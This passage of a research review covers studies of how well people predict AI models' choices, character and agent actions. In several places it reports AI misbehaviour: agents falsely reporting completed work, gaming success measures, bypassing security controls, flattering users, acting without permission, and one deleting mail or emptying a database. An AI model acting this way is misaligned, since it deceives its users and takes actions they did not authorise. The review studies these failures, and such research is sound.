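Ge and colleagues built all their questions from three pairs of gambles, chosen to show how people depart from maximising their average payoff, so the gap between people and reasoning models may be smaller in other decisions. Still, their result suggests that a reasoning model might bet everything in the 100-token bet, since each token bet returns 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 tokens on average. People bet 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would bet 36. If a reasoning model bet all 100, their prediction would be off by 64 tokens, compared with 25 for GPT-4o.

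In games with other players, the evidence is more mixed. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models often kept their money and let others pay, while other models almost never did. But models that don't reason are not always cooperative. GPT-4o, answering without reasoning, cooperated in only a tenth of its prisoner's dilemmas.

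AI models do not always choose the option that earns the most. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested non-reasoning models in a game where cooperating earned a player more whatever the other player did. The models cooperated only about 60% of the time. Someone who expected them to choose as a person would in their own place, or to choose whatever earned the most, would not have predicted this well.

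Wording and mood can affect decisions even in models that reason. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more money to a stranger after a manipulation meant to induce sadness, as people tend to do. The effect was weaker and less consistent in models that did not reason. If someone mentions a bereavement while asking an agent to handle a donation, the agent might therefore give more, though the experiment did not test this.

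These results suggest that reasoning models may be easier to predict for someone who works out which choice has the highest payoff, and harder for someone who asks what they would do themselves. He and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the second method, but did not ask them to predict a reasoning model.

### Learning from what an AI has done

People might get better at predicting an AI's decisions by watching it and adjusting their expectations. Most research on this tests whether they can tell when an AI's answer will be correct, which is easier to score than a choice that depends on taste.

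Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, covering subjects from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they changed it in ways that would make sense for a human test-taker. For example, someone who gets a chemistry question wrong will probably struggle with metabolism too.

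Language models did not always fit this pattern. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out which position one player would hold at the end of a football match after several swaps, but failed an almost identical question about another player. It also solved an economics problem but got basic arithmetic wrong. People who had seen its correct answers became more confident that it would get the other questions right, even though it got them wrong.

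Vafa and colleagues showed that a more capable model can do worse in use. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People who have seen the second model do advanced calculus will trust it with basic calculus. They may get more wrong answers from it than from the first model, which they use only for arithmetic.

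To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models, all now outdated. When a wrong answer counted as no worse than a missed chance to use the model, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When users needed to be at least 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca. That difference is small, and the expectations came from a program trained on the survey answers, not from people who had watched each model. The study is good evidence about how people generalise, but weaker evidence that stronger models mislead them more.

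Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a similar habit. People treat an AI's failure at something humans find easy, or its success at something humans find hard, as strong evidence about its overall ability. This would be sensible with a person, but an AI that fails an easy task may still perform well overall, and participants sometimes made bad decisions about whether to use it. An earlier summary of the work, in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users lost more trust after an unhelpful answer if it was also unlike what a person would have said, even though such answers were no less informative than other unhelpful ones.

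A later experiment found no clear effect of this kind on what people would pay. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the right to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people's general expectations of AI fell more after failures on simple diagrams.

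The number of errors had a clearer but surprisingly small effect. Participants bid an average of 27 cents after one error in ten and 21 cents after five. If they had expected the same success rates in their own attempts, the tool would have been worth about 45 cents in the first case and 25 in the second, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write their own requests to the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's, but they seem to have learned less from the errors than they could have.

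Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with odd failures if the pattern is clear. People know what to expect from a calculator, for example, even though it is nothing like a person. Users can likewise predict what an AI unlike themselves will do, provided they can learn how it differs from them.

This learning tends to be slow. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

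Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right half the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get five answers right and five wrong. If it then gets one more right, their estimate should rise by about 4.5 percentage points, to 6/11. A typical participant would have raised it by a little over 2 points.

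People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for people's estimates, the AI's real accuracy in the first task made no further difference. Biswas and colleagues consider this carryover irrational because they think people should start afresh with each new task. That seems too strict, since a real AI that is good at one thing is often good at others, and participants could not know that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately. The better criticism is that people expect an AI's abilities to be too alike. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected these abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they were not.

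Experience with an AI can also mislead people because its weaknesses are unevenly spread. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge that is safe near its pillars and weak between them. If the gaps between pillars alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars halves every gap, but 80% of the walk is still over the longer ones. A better AI can therefore fail less often and remain just as uneven. In the model, learning where the weak spots are is especially slow when tasks differ in many ways at once. This theory has no data behind it, but it offers one reason frequent users might predict no better than beginners.

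### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Learning from an AI's past behaviour would be easier if that behaviour were consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the consistency of nine models, ranging from small models to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result.

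Models answered 16 questions about each case. Some asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and others asked for a decision. Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For instance, a model might be told to recommend a kidney test if the chance of disease was above one in three. It might also have to decide whether to recommend the test if missing a case was twice as bad as a needless test, or whether to accept a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. A model trying to get the best average result should say yes to all three if it puts the chance of disease at 40%, and no to all three at 30%.

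Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarise each model's assessment of a case as a single number between 0 and 1. They estimated the number from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, when two cases got different answers to a question, the number put them in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions remained accurate for new wordings and for a new area. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, some of which were also less likely to answer yes when the decision was described as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

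This could make capable models easier to predict. If an agent treats equivalent requests alike, what a principal learns from one request will apply to others, and people who generalise from a few examples will make fewer mistakes. A single direct question may also help a lot. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers.

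But the predictions in this study came from a statistical model that had hundreds of examples of each AI's answers, not from people. An AI can also be consistent without deciding as its user would. One that always maximises the average payoff is consistent, but it would surprise a user who expected it to share their caution. The study tested only single answers, so it doesn't show whether an agent stays as consistent over a long series of steps.

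Even a coherent model can reach different views of the same case in different runs. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from the same piece of reasoning usually predicted a model's decisions better than evidence from another, but a principal can't see that reasoning before the run starts.

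## Writing a chatbot's instructions and predicting its character

Researchers wrote the instruction in the GPT-4o experiment. People might predict an AI better from an instruction they wrote themselves. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested such predictions at the MIT Media Lab with chatbots that people had designed.

Eighty US adults each wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation) for a chatbot meant to offer emotional support through difficult times. Before talking to it, they predicted its character on eight scales from 0 to 10, with opposite traits at the two ends. Five scales covered manner: empathetic or unempathetic, social or antisocial, encouraging or discouraging, funny or serious, and formal or casual. The other three covered safety and ran from honest to sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree),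 from factual to hallucinatory (prone to making things up), and from respectful to toxic. Participants then had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot and could rewrite the prompt during that time.

### From activations to trait scores

Karny and colleagues compared the predictions with scores computed from the model's activations, the numbers a language model produces internally as it processes text. Nobody judged how the chatbots behaved. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model with about three billion parameters. The method assumes that a trait such as empathy corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that a more empathetic chatbot's activations lie further along it. The researchers found the direction for each trait in three steps.

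1. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts. For empathy, one prompt in a pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. Haiku also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
2. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, which gave 400 answers. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, and the researchers dropped answers that didn't fit their prompt.
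3. The researchers averaged Llama's activations over the remaining empathetic answers, did the same for the unempathetic ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, b, is called a persona vector.

To score a participant's system prompt, they took the activations a at its last token, the final word or piece of a word, and measured how far these reached in the direction of b:

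s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the activations average (5, 1) in empathetic answers and (1, 4) in unempathetic ones. Then b is (4, −3), which has length 5. A system prompt with activations (3, −1) scores (12 + 3)/5, or 3.

The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1. They had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait, or its opposite, as strongly as possible, then divided the scores by the most extreme ones these prompts produced. If the highest score for empathy was 6, the prompt in the example would get a rescaled score of 0.5, which would count as 0.5 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic".

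As a check, Haiku wrote 25 more prompts for each trait, expressing it at five strengths. The requested strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained a little over half for encouragement and sycophancy, but only 34% for hallucination.

### Right order, wrong level

Splitting eight scales at the middle gives sixteen traits. None of the chatbots scored above zero for "toxic", which left fifteen to analyse. On all fifteen, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have a chatbot that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68. Yet on eleven traits, the average prediction was too high or too low.

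| Trait | Predictions compared with scores | Size of the bias (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | Too high | 1.19 |
| Honest | Too high | 1.06 |
| Factual | Too high | 0.98 |
| Empathetic | Too high | 0.74 |
| Social | About right | 0.03 |
| Sycophantic | Too low | −0.42 |
| Serious | Too low | −1.82 |

Here, Cohen's d is the average error divided by the standard deviation of the errors. A large value means most people erred in the same direction, though not necessarily by much.

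Predictions can be in the right order and still be at the wrong level. Suppose three people predict empathy scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for their chatbots, and the actual scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is at least 0.4 too high. Correlation stays the same if one adds a constant to all the predictions or multiplies them by a positive number. Calibration, in the sense used here, means that the predicted levels match the actual ones. The average squared error contains both kinds of mistake:

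average squared error = (p̄ − ȳ)² + (σₚ − σᵧ)² + 2σₚσᵧ(1 − r)

Here p̄ and ȳ are the average prediction and the average score, σₚ and σᵧ are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The first two terms measure errors in level and spread, and only the last term depends on r. In the example, the last term is zero, so the entire error of about 0.26 comes from poor calibration.

Someone choosing the more honest of two draft prompts only needs to predict how they will rank, but someone deciding whether a chatbot is honest enough to give to a grieving relative needs to predict how honest it will be. The correlations in this experiment compare different people, each of whom made one set of predictions about one chatbot. They show that people whose chatbots were warmer tended to predict more warmth. The experiment did not test whether one person could rank several of their own drafts.

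People expected more of most desirable traits and less sycophancy than the scores showed, which Karny and colleagues describe as optimism. That description doesn't fit all the errors. The most consistent error was about seriousness, which the researchers class as neutral, and people slightly underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be. The results for "honest" and "sycophantic" also come from the same scale, so they count as one piece of evidence.

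### Problems with the yardstick

The errors of level depend on what a score of zero or one means. In the two-number example, activations exactly halfway between the empathetic and unempathetic averages would be (3, 2.5). Their score is 0.9, or 0.15 after rescaling, although one would expect a neutral chatbot to get zero. The procedure does not rule out such an offset in the real scores. An offset would shift all the chatbots' scores for a trait in the same direction, which would hardly affect the correlations but would look like a bias shared by nearly all participants. The check with Haiku's prompts would not reveal it, because the check only tested whether scores rose in a straight line.

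The top of the scale has a similar problem. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. If a one-sentence prompt set the maximum for empathy, a participant who asked for the same thing in a paragraph would get a lower score, and their prediction would seem too optimistic.

Participants also could not know what the numbers stood for. Someone who answers 9 out of 10 for honesty may just mean "very honest", but the researchers converted that answer to 0.8, which on their scale means four-fifths of the way to the most extreme prompt Haiku could produce. They acknowledge that the scale, with only five steps on either side of the middle, may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended. The correlations are therefore better evidence than the gaps between predicted and measured scores, though people might well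 be too optimistic as well.

A deeper difficulty is that a persona score doesn't directly measure behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that persona vectors summarise a model's representations and do not fully explain how it works. Haiku's test prompts showed that the scores follow what a prompt asks for. Independent readers would have to rate the conversations to establish whether the scores also match what the chatbot does.

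*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports the same team's next experiment, in which one participant asked a chatbot for advice on making friends. The participant found it "very kind and empathetic", but its empathy score was negative on every turn. The researchers counted the participant's rating as a very large error, even though they agreed that the replies read as supportive. For someone looking for comfort, the replies are what matter, and by that standard the participant may have been right.

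The model is another reason for caution. The team switched to Llama 3.1 8B for the later experiment because smaller models, including the one used in 2025, conversed inconsistently. A prompt's effect on such a model may be hard for anyone to predict, and models in wide use in 2026 are far more capable. Someone who could perfectly predict a chatbot's manner would also still know little about what an agent will do, since an email assistant can be warm, honest and respectful and still archive the wrong folder.

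### A chart that people liked

After making their predictions, 42 of the 80 participants saw a circular chart of their chatbot's persona scores, in which each trait had a wedge that was longer for higher scores. The others saw only a list of the traits with definitions. People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

The chart had little visible effect on what participants did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts with it and 1.58 without it, and their final chatbots had similar scores. The two groups were also about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. But people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more at the end, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for those who had not.

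In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn took these results to mean that "transparency alone is not enough". But the evidence that the chart caused the extra trust is weak. The group that saw it had reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the increase in trust during the session did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.437). Of ten comparisons between the groups, only the difference in final trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.042).

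The experiment also does not show whether the chart helps people predict a chatbot's traits, because participants made their only trait predictions before it appeared. The chart might have helped at least one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot gave these little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot.

The 2026 experiment did collect predictions with the chart on screen. Its 246 participants each completed two sessions, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bold role-playing character, in varying order. In each session they read the chatbot's ready-made system prompt and predicted six traits. About two-thirds saw a chart in the second session. They made smaller errors than the rest (d = −0.49), but the chart displayed the scores they were trying to predict, so Karny and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check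 that people had understood the chart.

In the first session, when no participants had a chart, their typical error before chatting was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-player, on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated the traits again after ten minutes of conversation, and their errors were 0.64 and 0.69 when compared with the chatbot's average scores during the chat. The group that never saw a chart ended the study more confident in its ability to predict the model, by 0.41 points out of 7. If the scores are a fair standard, talking to a chatbot made people more confident in their predictions but not more accurate.

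### Prompts for an agent that chooses

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) avoided the problem of scoring character by having people instruct an AI that made choices. The 267 US participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each then wrote a prompt describing their preferences to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, which would choose for them from 13 new pairs. Participants also made these new choices themselves. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

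An agent given a participant's prompt made the same choice as the participant 71% of the time, about 6 percentage points more often than an agent told nothing about them (65%). An agent that saw the participant's 13 earlier choices instead of the prompt matched 74% of the time, and one that used a description Claude wrote from those choices matched 73%. A written description could therefore convey preferences about as well as examples did, but participants had trouble writing one. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions.

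Participants guessed how many choices each agent would match, earning 25 cents for a correct guess. They also picked one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which was not reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. Those who picked the agent with their own prompt expected it to do better than the one that had seen their choices, but on average it did worse.

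These guesses are closer to a principal's forecast than ratings of a chatbot's warmth are, because people had written the instruction and the agent then acted on it. But people guessed only how often the agent would agree with its principal, not which lottery it would pick. A person could guess the total correctly and still be wrong about which choices the two would disagree on.

How much weight an agent gives a written instruction also depends on the model. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the prompt and the earlier choices, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the prompt in 67% of its cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A principal who had learned to predict one model could therefore be wrong about the other, even when using the same prompt.

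Testing and correcting an agent can give people unjustified confidence in it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent their views on household energy. Participants edited a description of themselves, compared the agent's answers with their own on three scenarios, and revised the description where the answers clearly differed. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

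On new scenarios, agreement between people and their agents ranged from almost none to complete. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents, which had no information about anyone's car, cited the benefits for the grid.

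Fell measured satisfaction rather than forecasts, and with 12 participants the numbers are only illustrative. But the participants' confidence could have come from the procedure. They kept revising their instructions until the agent gave good answers to the scenarios in front of them, and never saw how it did on the others. A principal can test how well they predict an agent by setting some cases aside while revising, then writing down what they expect the agent to do in each before running it.

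## What users of acting agents did not expect

A user who dislikes a chatbot's tone can close the window with no other consequences, but an agent may have sent an email or saved a file before the user reads its answer. Several research teams have watched people give agents such tasks, or have collected accounts from people who did, but they seldom asked anyone to predict what the agent would do. Most of their findings concern actions that people disliked, and only some of those actions surprised them.

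### Twenty students and an email to a professor

For *Assistant or Actor?*, researchers at Virginia Tech gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to do with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's mail. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could do so many different things. They worked on a computer that the researchers had filled with invented documents and connected to a test email account. Everyone did the tasks in the same order:

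1. find the deadline for paying tuition in a folder of receipts and financial aid records;
2. write and send an email asking a professor for clarification, using meeting notes and project files;
3. compare three internship offers and recommend one;
4. plan two days around three assignments, a club meeting, a shift at work and revision for an exam;
5. work out which file was the final version of an assignment and whether anything was missing.

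After each task, the students rated seven aspects of it from 1 to 5. Three of the average ratings bear on expectations.

| Task | It succeeded | It should ask before acting | I understood beforehand what it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the deadline | 4.80 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Sending the email | 3.70 | 4.65 | 3.20 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Planning two days | 4.30 | 2.55 | 3.75 |
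| Checking the assignment | 4.80 | 2.40 | 3.70 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing the student a draft. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. The task was to send an email, and one student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text, in case they wanted to add or remove something.

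The students' unanimous answer is weaker evidence than their rating of 4.65. Every student had to name something confusing or risky, so even one who was barely concerned would have given an answer. With the rating, students were free to choose a low number, and they did so for the other four tasks.

High stakes alone did not make students want to be asked. The researchers designed the assignment check to have the highest stakes, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file for a grade, but students gave it the lowest rating for wanting to be asked. In that task, OpenClaw only named a file, and the student could check it before submitting. The email was different because nobody could take it back and another person would read it. The researchers acknowledge that the study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

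The planning task produced a clearer surprise. OpenClaw gave the students a schedule in its reply, but it also saved a file in their folder, which the task had not called for. Eight of the 20 wrote that the file surprised them, and one complained that OpenClaw had "failed to mention" it. They found the schedule itself useful.

### Regret without surprise

The Virginia Tech researchers call the reaction to the email "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it did it competently, but regrets that it acted without explicit permission. The researchers contrast this with a trust violation, in which the output is wrong or harmful, and with automation surprise, which they describe as confusion about what a system did or why. A clearer explanation of the agent's actions might clear up the confusion, but it would not help someone who already understands that the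 agent sent the email.

The distinction is useful, but *Assistant or Actor?* does not apply it consistently. It counts the unexpected schedule file as a case of delegation regret, although the students who mentioned the file said it had surprised them. The file was an automation surprise in the broader aviation sense, and students could also have regretted it. The students never rated regret, so the researchers inferred it from written comments and ratings of success. The email had the lowest success ratings, so some students may have disliked its text as well as the fact that it was sent.

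To sort such cases, we need to know both whether the user predicted the action and whether they wanted it, because neither answer determines the other.

| | The principal wanted it | The principal did not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted** | The agent searches the folder and finds the deadline | The agent sends an email without a draft, as the student knew it would |
| **Not predicted** | The agent does research that the user had expected to supply | The agent saves an extra file |

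Foresight is about whether people predicted the action, while delegation regret is about whether they wanted it. A student who assumed that OpenClaw would show a draft of an email would give a high rating for wanting to be asked. So would a student who knew that it would send the email straight away and disapproved, even though only this second student predicted the action correctly.

The study's closest measure of foresight was students' own rating of how well they had understood beforehand what OpenClaw would do. The email task got the lowest score, 3.20, but the differences between tasks were small enough to be due to chance. Students also gave this rating after watching the agent, when it is easy to feel they had known all along. The airline pilots who could not say how their autothrottle worked show how unreliable such self-ratings can be. Asking students one question before each task,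 such as how likely OpenClaw was to send the email without showing a draft, would have tested their foresight directly.

Before they started, 15 of the 20 students had named security and unintended actions among their main worries about using OpenClaw. But a general worry that an agent might do something unintended fits almost anything it does, so it would not have led a student to look for an extra file.

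### First encounters with Operator and Manus

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, asked 31 people who had never used an agent before to think aloud while using agents. People thinking aloud tend to mention a surprise as it happens, so researchers don't have to rely on participants' memories. The agents were Manus, which can browse the web, write programs and create files, and OpenAI's Operator, which worked through a web browser and has since become part of ChatGPT Agent. Each person tried two of three tasks, for 20 minutes each, while a researcher watched over a video call. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, to make slides for a ten-minute talk, and to decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants chose their own destinations and topics and wrote their own instructions.

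Several surprises were about how the agents worked, not what they produced. One person, watching Manus write its slides in HTML, the language of web pages, said, "I wasn't expecting it to make the slides all in HTML!" Another saw Operator writing code and began to doubt that it would produce the right thing. Operator also repeatedly asked participants to sign in to Google Slides, though they had assumed it could make slides by itself. The button for signing in was labelled "Take Over", and some participants thought it was asking them to make the slides. One compared this to giving someone a job and having it thrown back.

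Other users got content they did not expect. Someone who asked for slides about bats got a series of photographs with very little text, and complained that the agent had taken them for an expert. An experienced traveller got basic advice on currency and whether to smile in public.

People also sometimes expected too little of an agent. One participant had expected to supply the source material for a talk, but the agent did the research itself and arranged it into slides. A study that looked only for complaints would miss mistaken expectations of this kind.

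Participants often knew that they couldn't predict what would happen. Shome and colleagues call the result "prompt gambling", in which people hesitate over an instruction because they fear it will set off something long or excessive. To protect themselves, some participants wrote a very detailed instruction, feeling that everything depended on getting it right the first time. Others gave only the first step and meant to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole job.

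One participant explained why it was hard to get the detail right: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". People can't predict how an agent will fill a gap in their instructions if they haven't noticed the gap. The travellers wanted flights that met all their preferences for airline miles, number of stops and time of day, and many said they would rather choose a flight themselves than try to describe these preferences.

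Even with someone watching, mistaken beliefs could go unnoticed. Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one error in the agent's operation. When this happened, Operator often froze without any message, and many people did not realise that it had failed. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own instruction. People who misunderstand why a run failed will carry that misunderstanding into their next prediction.

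Shome and colleagues did not count the surprises, so their study shows which kinds of mistaken expectation occur but not how common they are. The participants were also beginners using products from 2025. A week of practice would probably teach most people that an agent may write slides in code. It is less clear that practice would help people notice what they had left out of an instruction.

### A researcher playing the agent

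A real agent may behave differently for each person, which makes people's reactions to it hard to compare. To avoid this problem, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Apple had a researcher pretend to be the agent, a method called a Wizard of Oz study. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* describes how 20 Apple employees tried out what they thought was a simple agent that worked in a web browser. They typed instructions and watched the cursor move on their screens while the researcher controlled it from another room. The researcher told them this only at the end.

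The researcher followed a script with planned difficulties. Ten participants used a holiday rental website and asked about a trip to Springfield, a name shared by several places. The supposed agent later got stuck in a loop looking for waterfront homes under $500 a night and selected the wrong dates for a stay. The other ten shopped on Apple's website. They asked about "Apple TV", which matched more than one item, and later for a yellow iPad mini, which the agent could not find. The agent also chose the wrong warranty, and when participants wanted more guidance about warranties, it opened a customer service chat.

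Participants disagreed about what an agent should do with an ambiguous request. One said that a personal assistant would know which city the user meant and should just make the booking. Another did not want the agent to guess, because they might never notice that there was a second product. A third accepted a guess when the options were similar, but not when they were completely different items.

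Participants agreed more about consequences, and consistently wanted the agent to get permission before doing anything irreversible. One found it "a bit scary" that the agent seemed about to start a voice call with a stranger. But they did not want to approve everything. One wanted to hear nothing from the agent until the last click of a purchase. Another thought people would soon let an agent order a pizza without asking, once it had got a few orders right. Participants also wanted to know if the agent changed a plan it had agreed on with them.

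In most of these remarks, participants described how they wanted an agent to behave, not what they thought it would do. The disagreement over Springfield means that no single rule for ambiguous requests will please everyone, but a person who knew the rule could predict the agent's choice even if they disliked it. The participants worked for a technology company, already knew something about such agents, and were talking to colleagues, so their wishes may not be typical.

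Watching an agent work is users' best opportunity to learn how it works, which helps them predict what it will do. One participant pointed out that seeing the agent scroll through the rentals would reveal whether it had looked at only six of them. But participants generally said they would not watch an agent closely in everyday use, because using it would then save them little time.

Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the agent would do, though their method would suit such a test. The researcher knew before each task which dates or warranty the agent would get wrong, so could have checked each prediction against a known answer. The test would show what people expect from an agent in the same situation, but not how well they predict real agents, because the researchers chose the mistakes.

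### Complaints on Reddit

An hour-long study with invented documents can't cover the range of what agents do in people's actual work, so researchers have turned to Reddit. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched it for combinations of terms that included "Operator", "mistake" and "fault". They read 1,850 posts and kept 221 about bad outcomes that users had not anticipated. Because they searched for mistakes, the 221 posts don't show how often agents make them. They recognized that social media posts could be biased and also interviewed 14 users.

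Mittal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, collected all the English posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and coding tools between January 2025 and June 2026, rather than searching by keyword. They first read posts until they had 120 that described failures, and sorted these into categories. They then had GPT-5.1 look for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories and brought the total to 23. The resulting scheme, MANDATE, covers how an agent behaves while carrying out a task. It excludes complaints that an agent simply wasn't good enough at something, and reports of outages and slow service.

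GPT-5.1 then labelled every post and found failures in 4,367 of them. To check its labels, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts. Nearly all the failures it flagged were real, with an average precision of 0.95 across categories, but its average recall was 0.66, so it missed about a third of the failures the researchers found. It may have missed more in the full collection, because about 70 of the 95 posts were ones it had already flagged, and the check therefore covered few posts where it had found no failure.

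Agents that kept running without making progress were the largest category, at 15.4% of the failures, compared with 13.0% for ignored instructions. In another 10.3%, the agent falsely reported what it had done. For example, one agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one was unchanged. False reports can also make later predictions worse, because a user who believes them will misunderstand how the agent behaves.

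The share of adherence failures, which include ignored instructions and departures from the plan, fell from 31% to 21% over these 18 months, but the share can fall without any improvement in the agents. For example, if 31 of 100 failures reported in one month are adherence failures, and that number stays the same while all other reports rise from 69 to 119, the share drops to 31/150, or 21%.

Some of this may have happened. The share of reports about agents that ran too long, cost too much or stopped too early rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month over the same period, perhaps because people were delegating longer tasks. Tests that give agents clear rules and count violations are better evidence of whether agents have become more obedient.

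### What people recall and what they recognise

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed their 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers. Participants first answered an open question about a time they had used an agent and whether anything had gone wrong or had not worked as they expected. They then read five scenarios of about 150 words, each describing a different kind of failure, and said whether that kind of failure had ever happened to them.

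GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from real posts. In one, a developer asks an agent to stop an app from creating two types of notification. The agent proposes a plan that includes a tool for deleting old notifications, which the developer can choose to run later. A few minutes later, the app's database is empty.

How often people recalled a type of failure unaided was almost unrelated to how often they recognised it. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between the two was −0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean unrelated orders. The ranking from Reddit was also almost unrelated to what people recognised, with a correlation of 0.03. The mismatch is clear in the categories that the fewest and the most people had experienced.

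| Kind of failure | Share of Reddit failures | Survey participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Unjustified confidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
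| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Part of this mismatch arises because the open question asked for only one occasion, so someone who had seen ten kinds of failure might mention only the most memorable. Only 36 people described a specific failure, which is too few to rank 23 categories precisely. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35. The result still shows that the stories people volunteer are a poor guide to what has happened to them, though it doesn't show that they would have been unable to recall other failures if asked for more.

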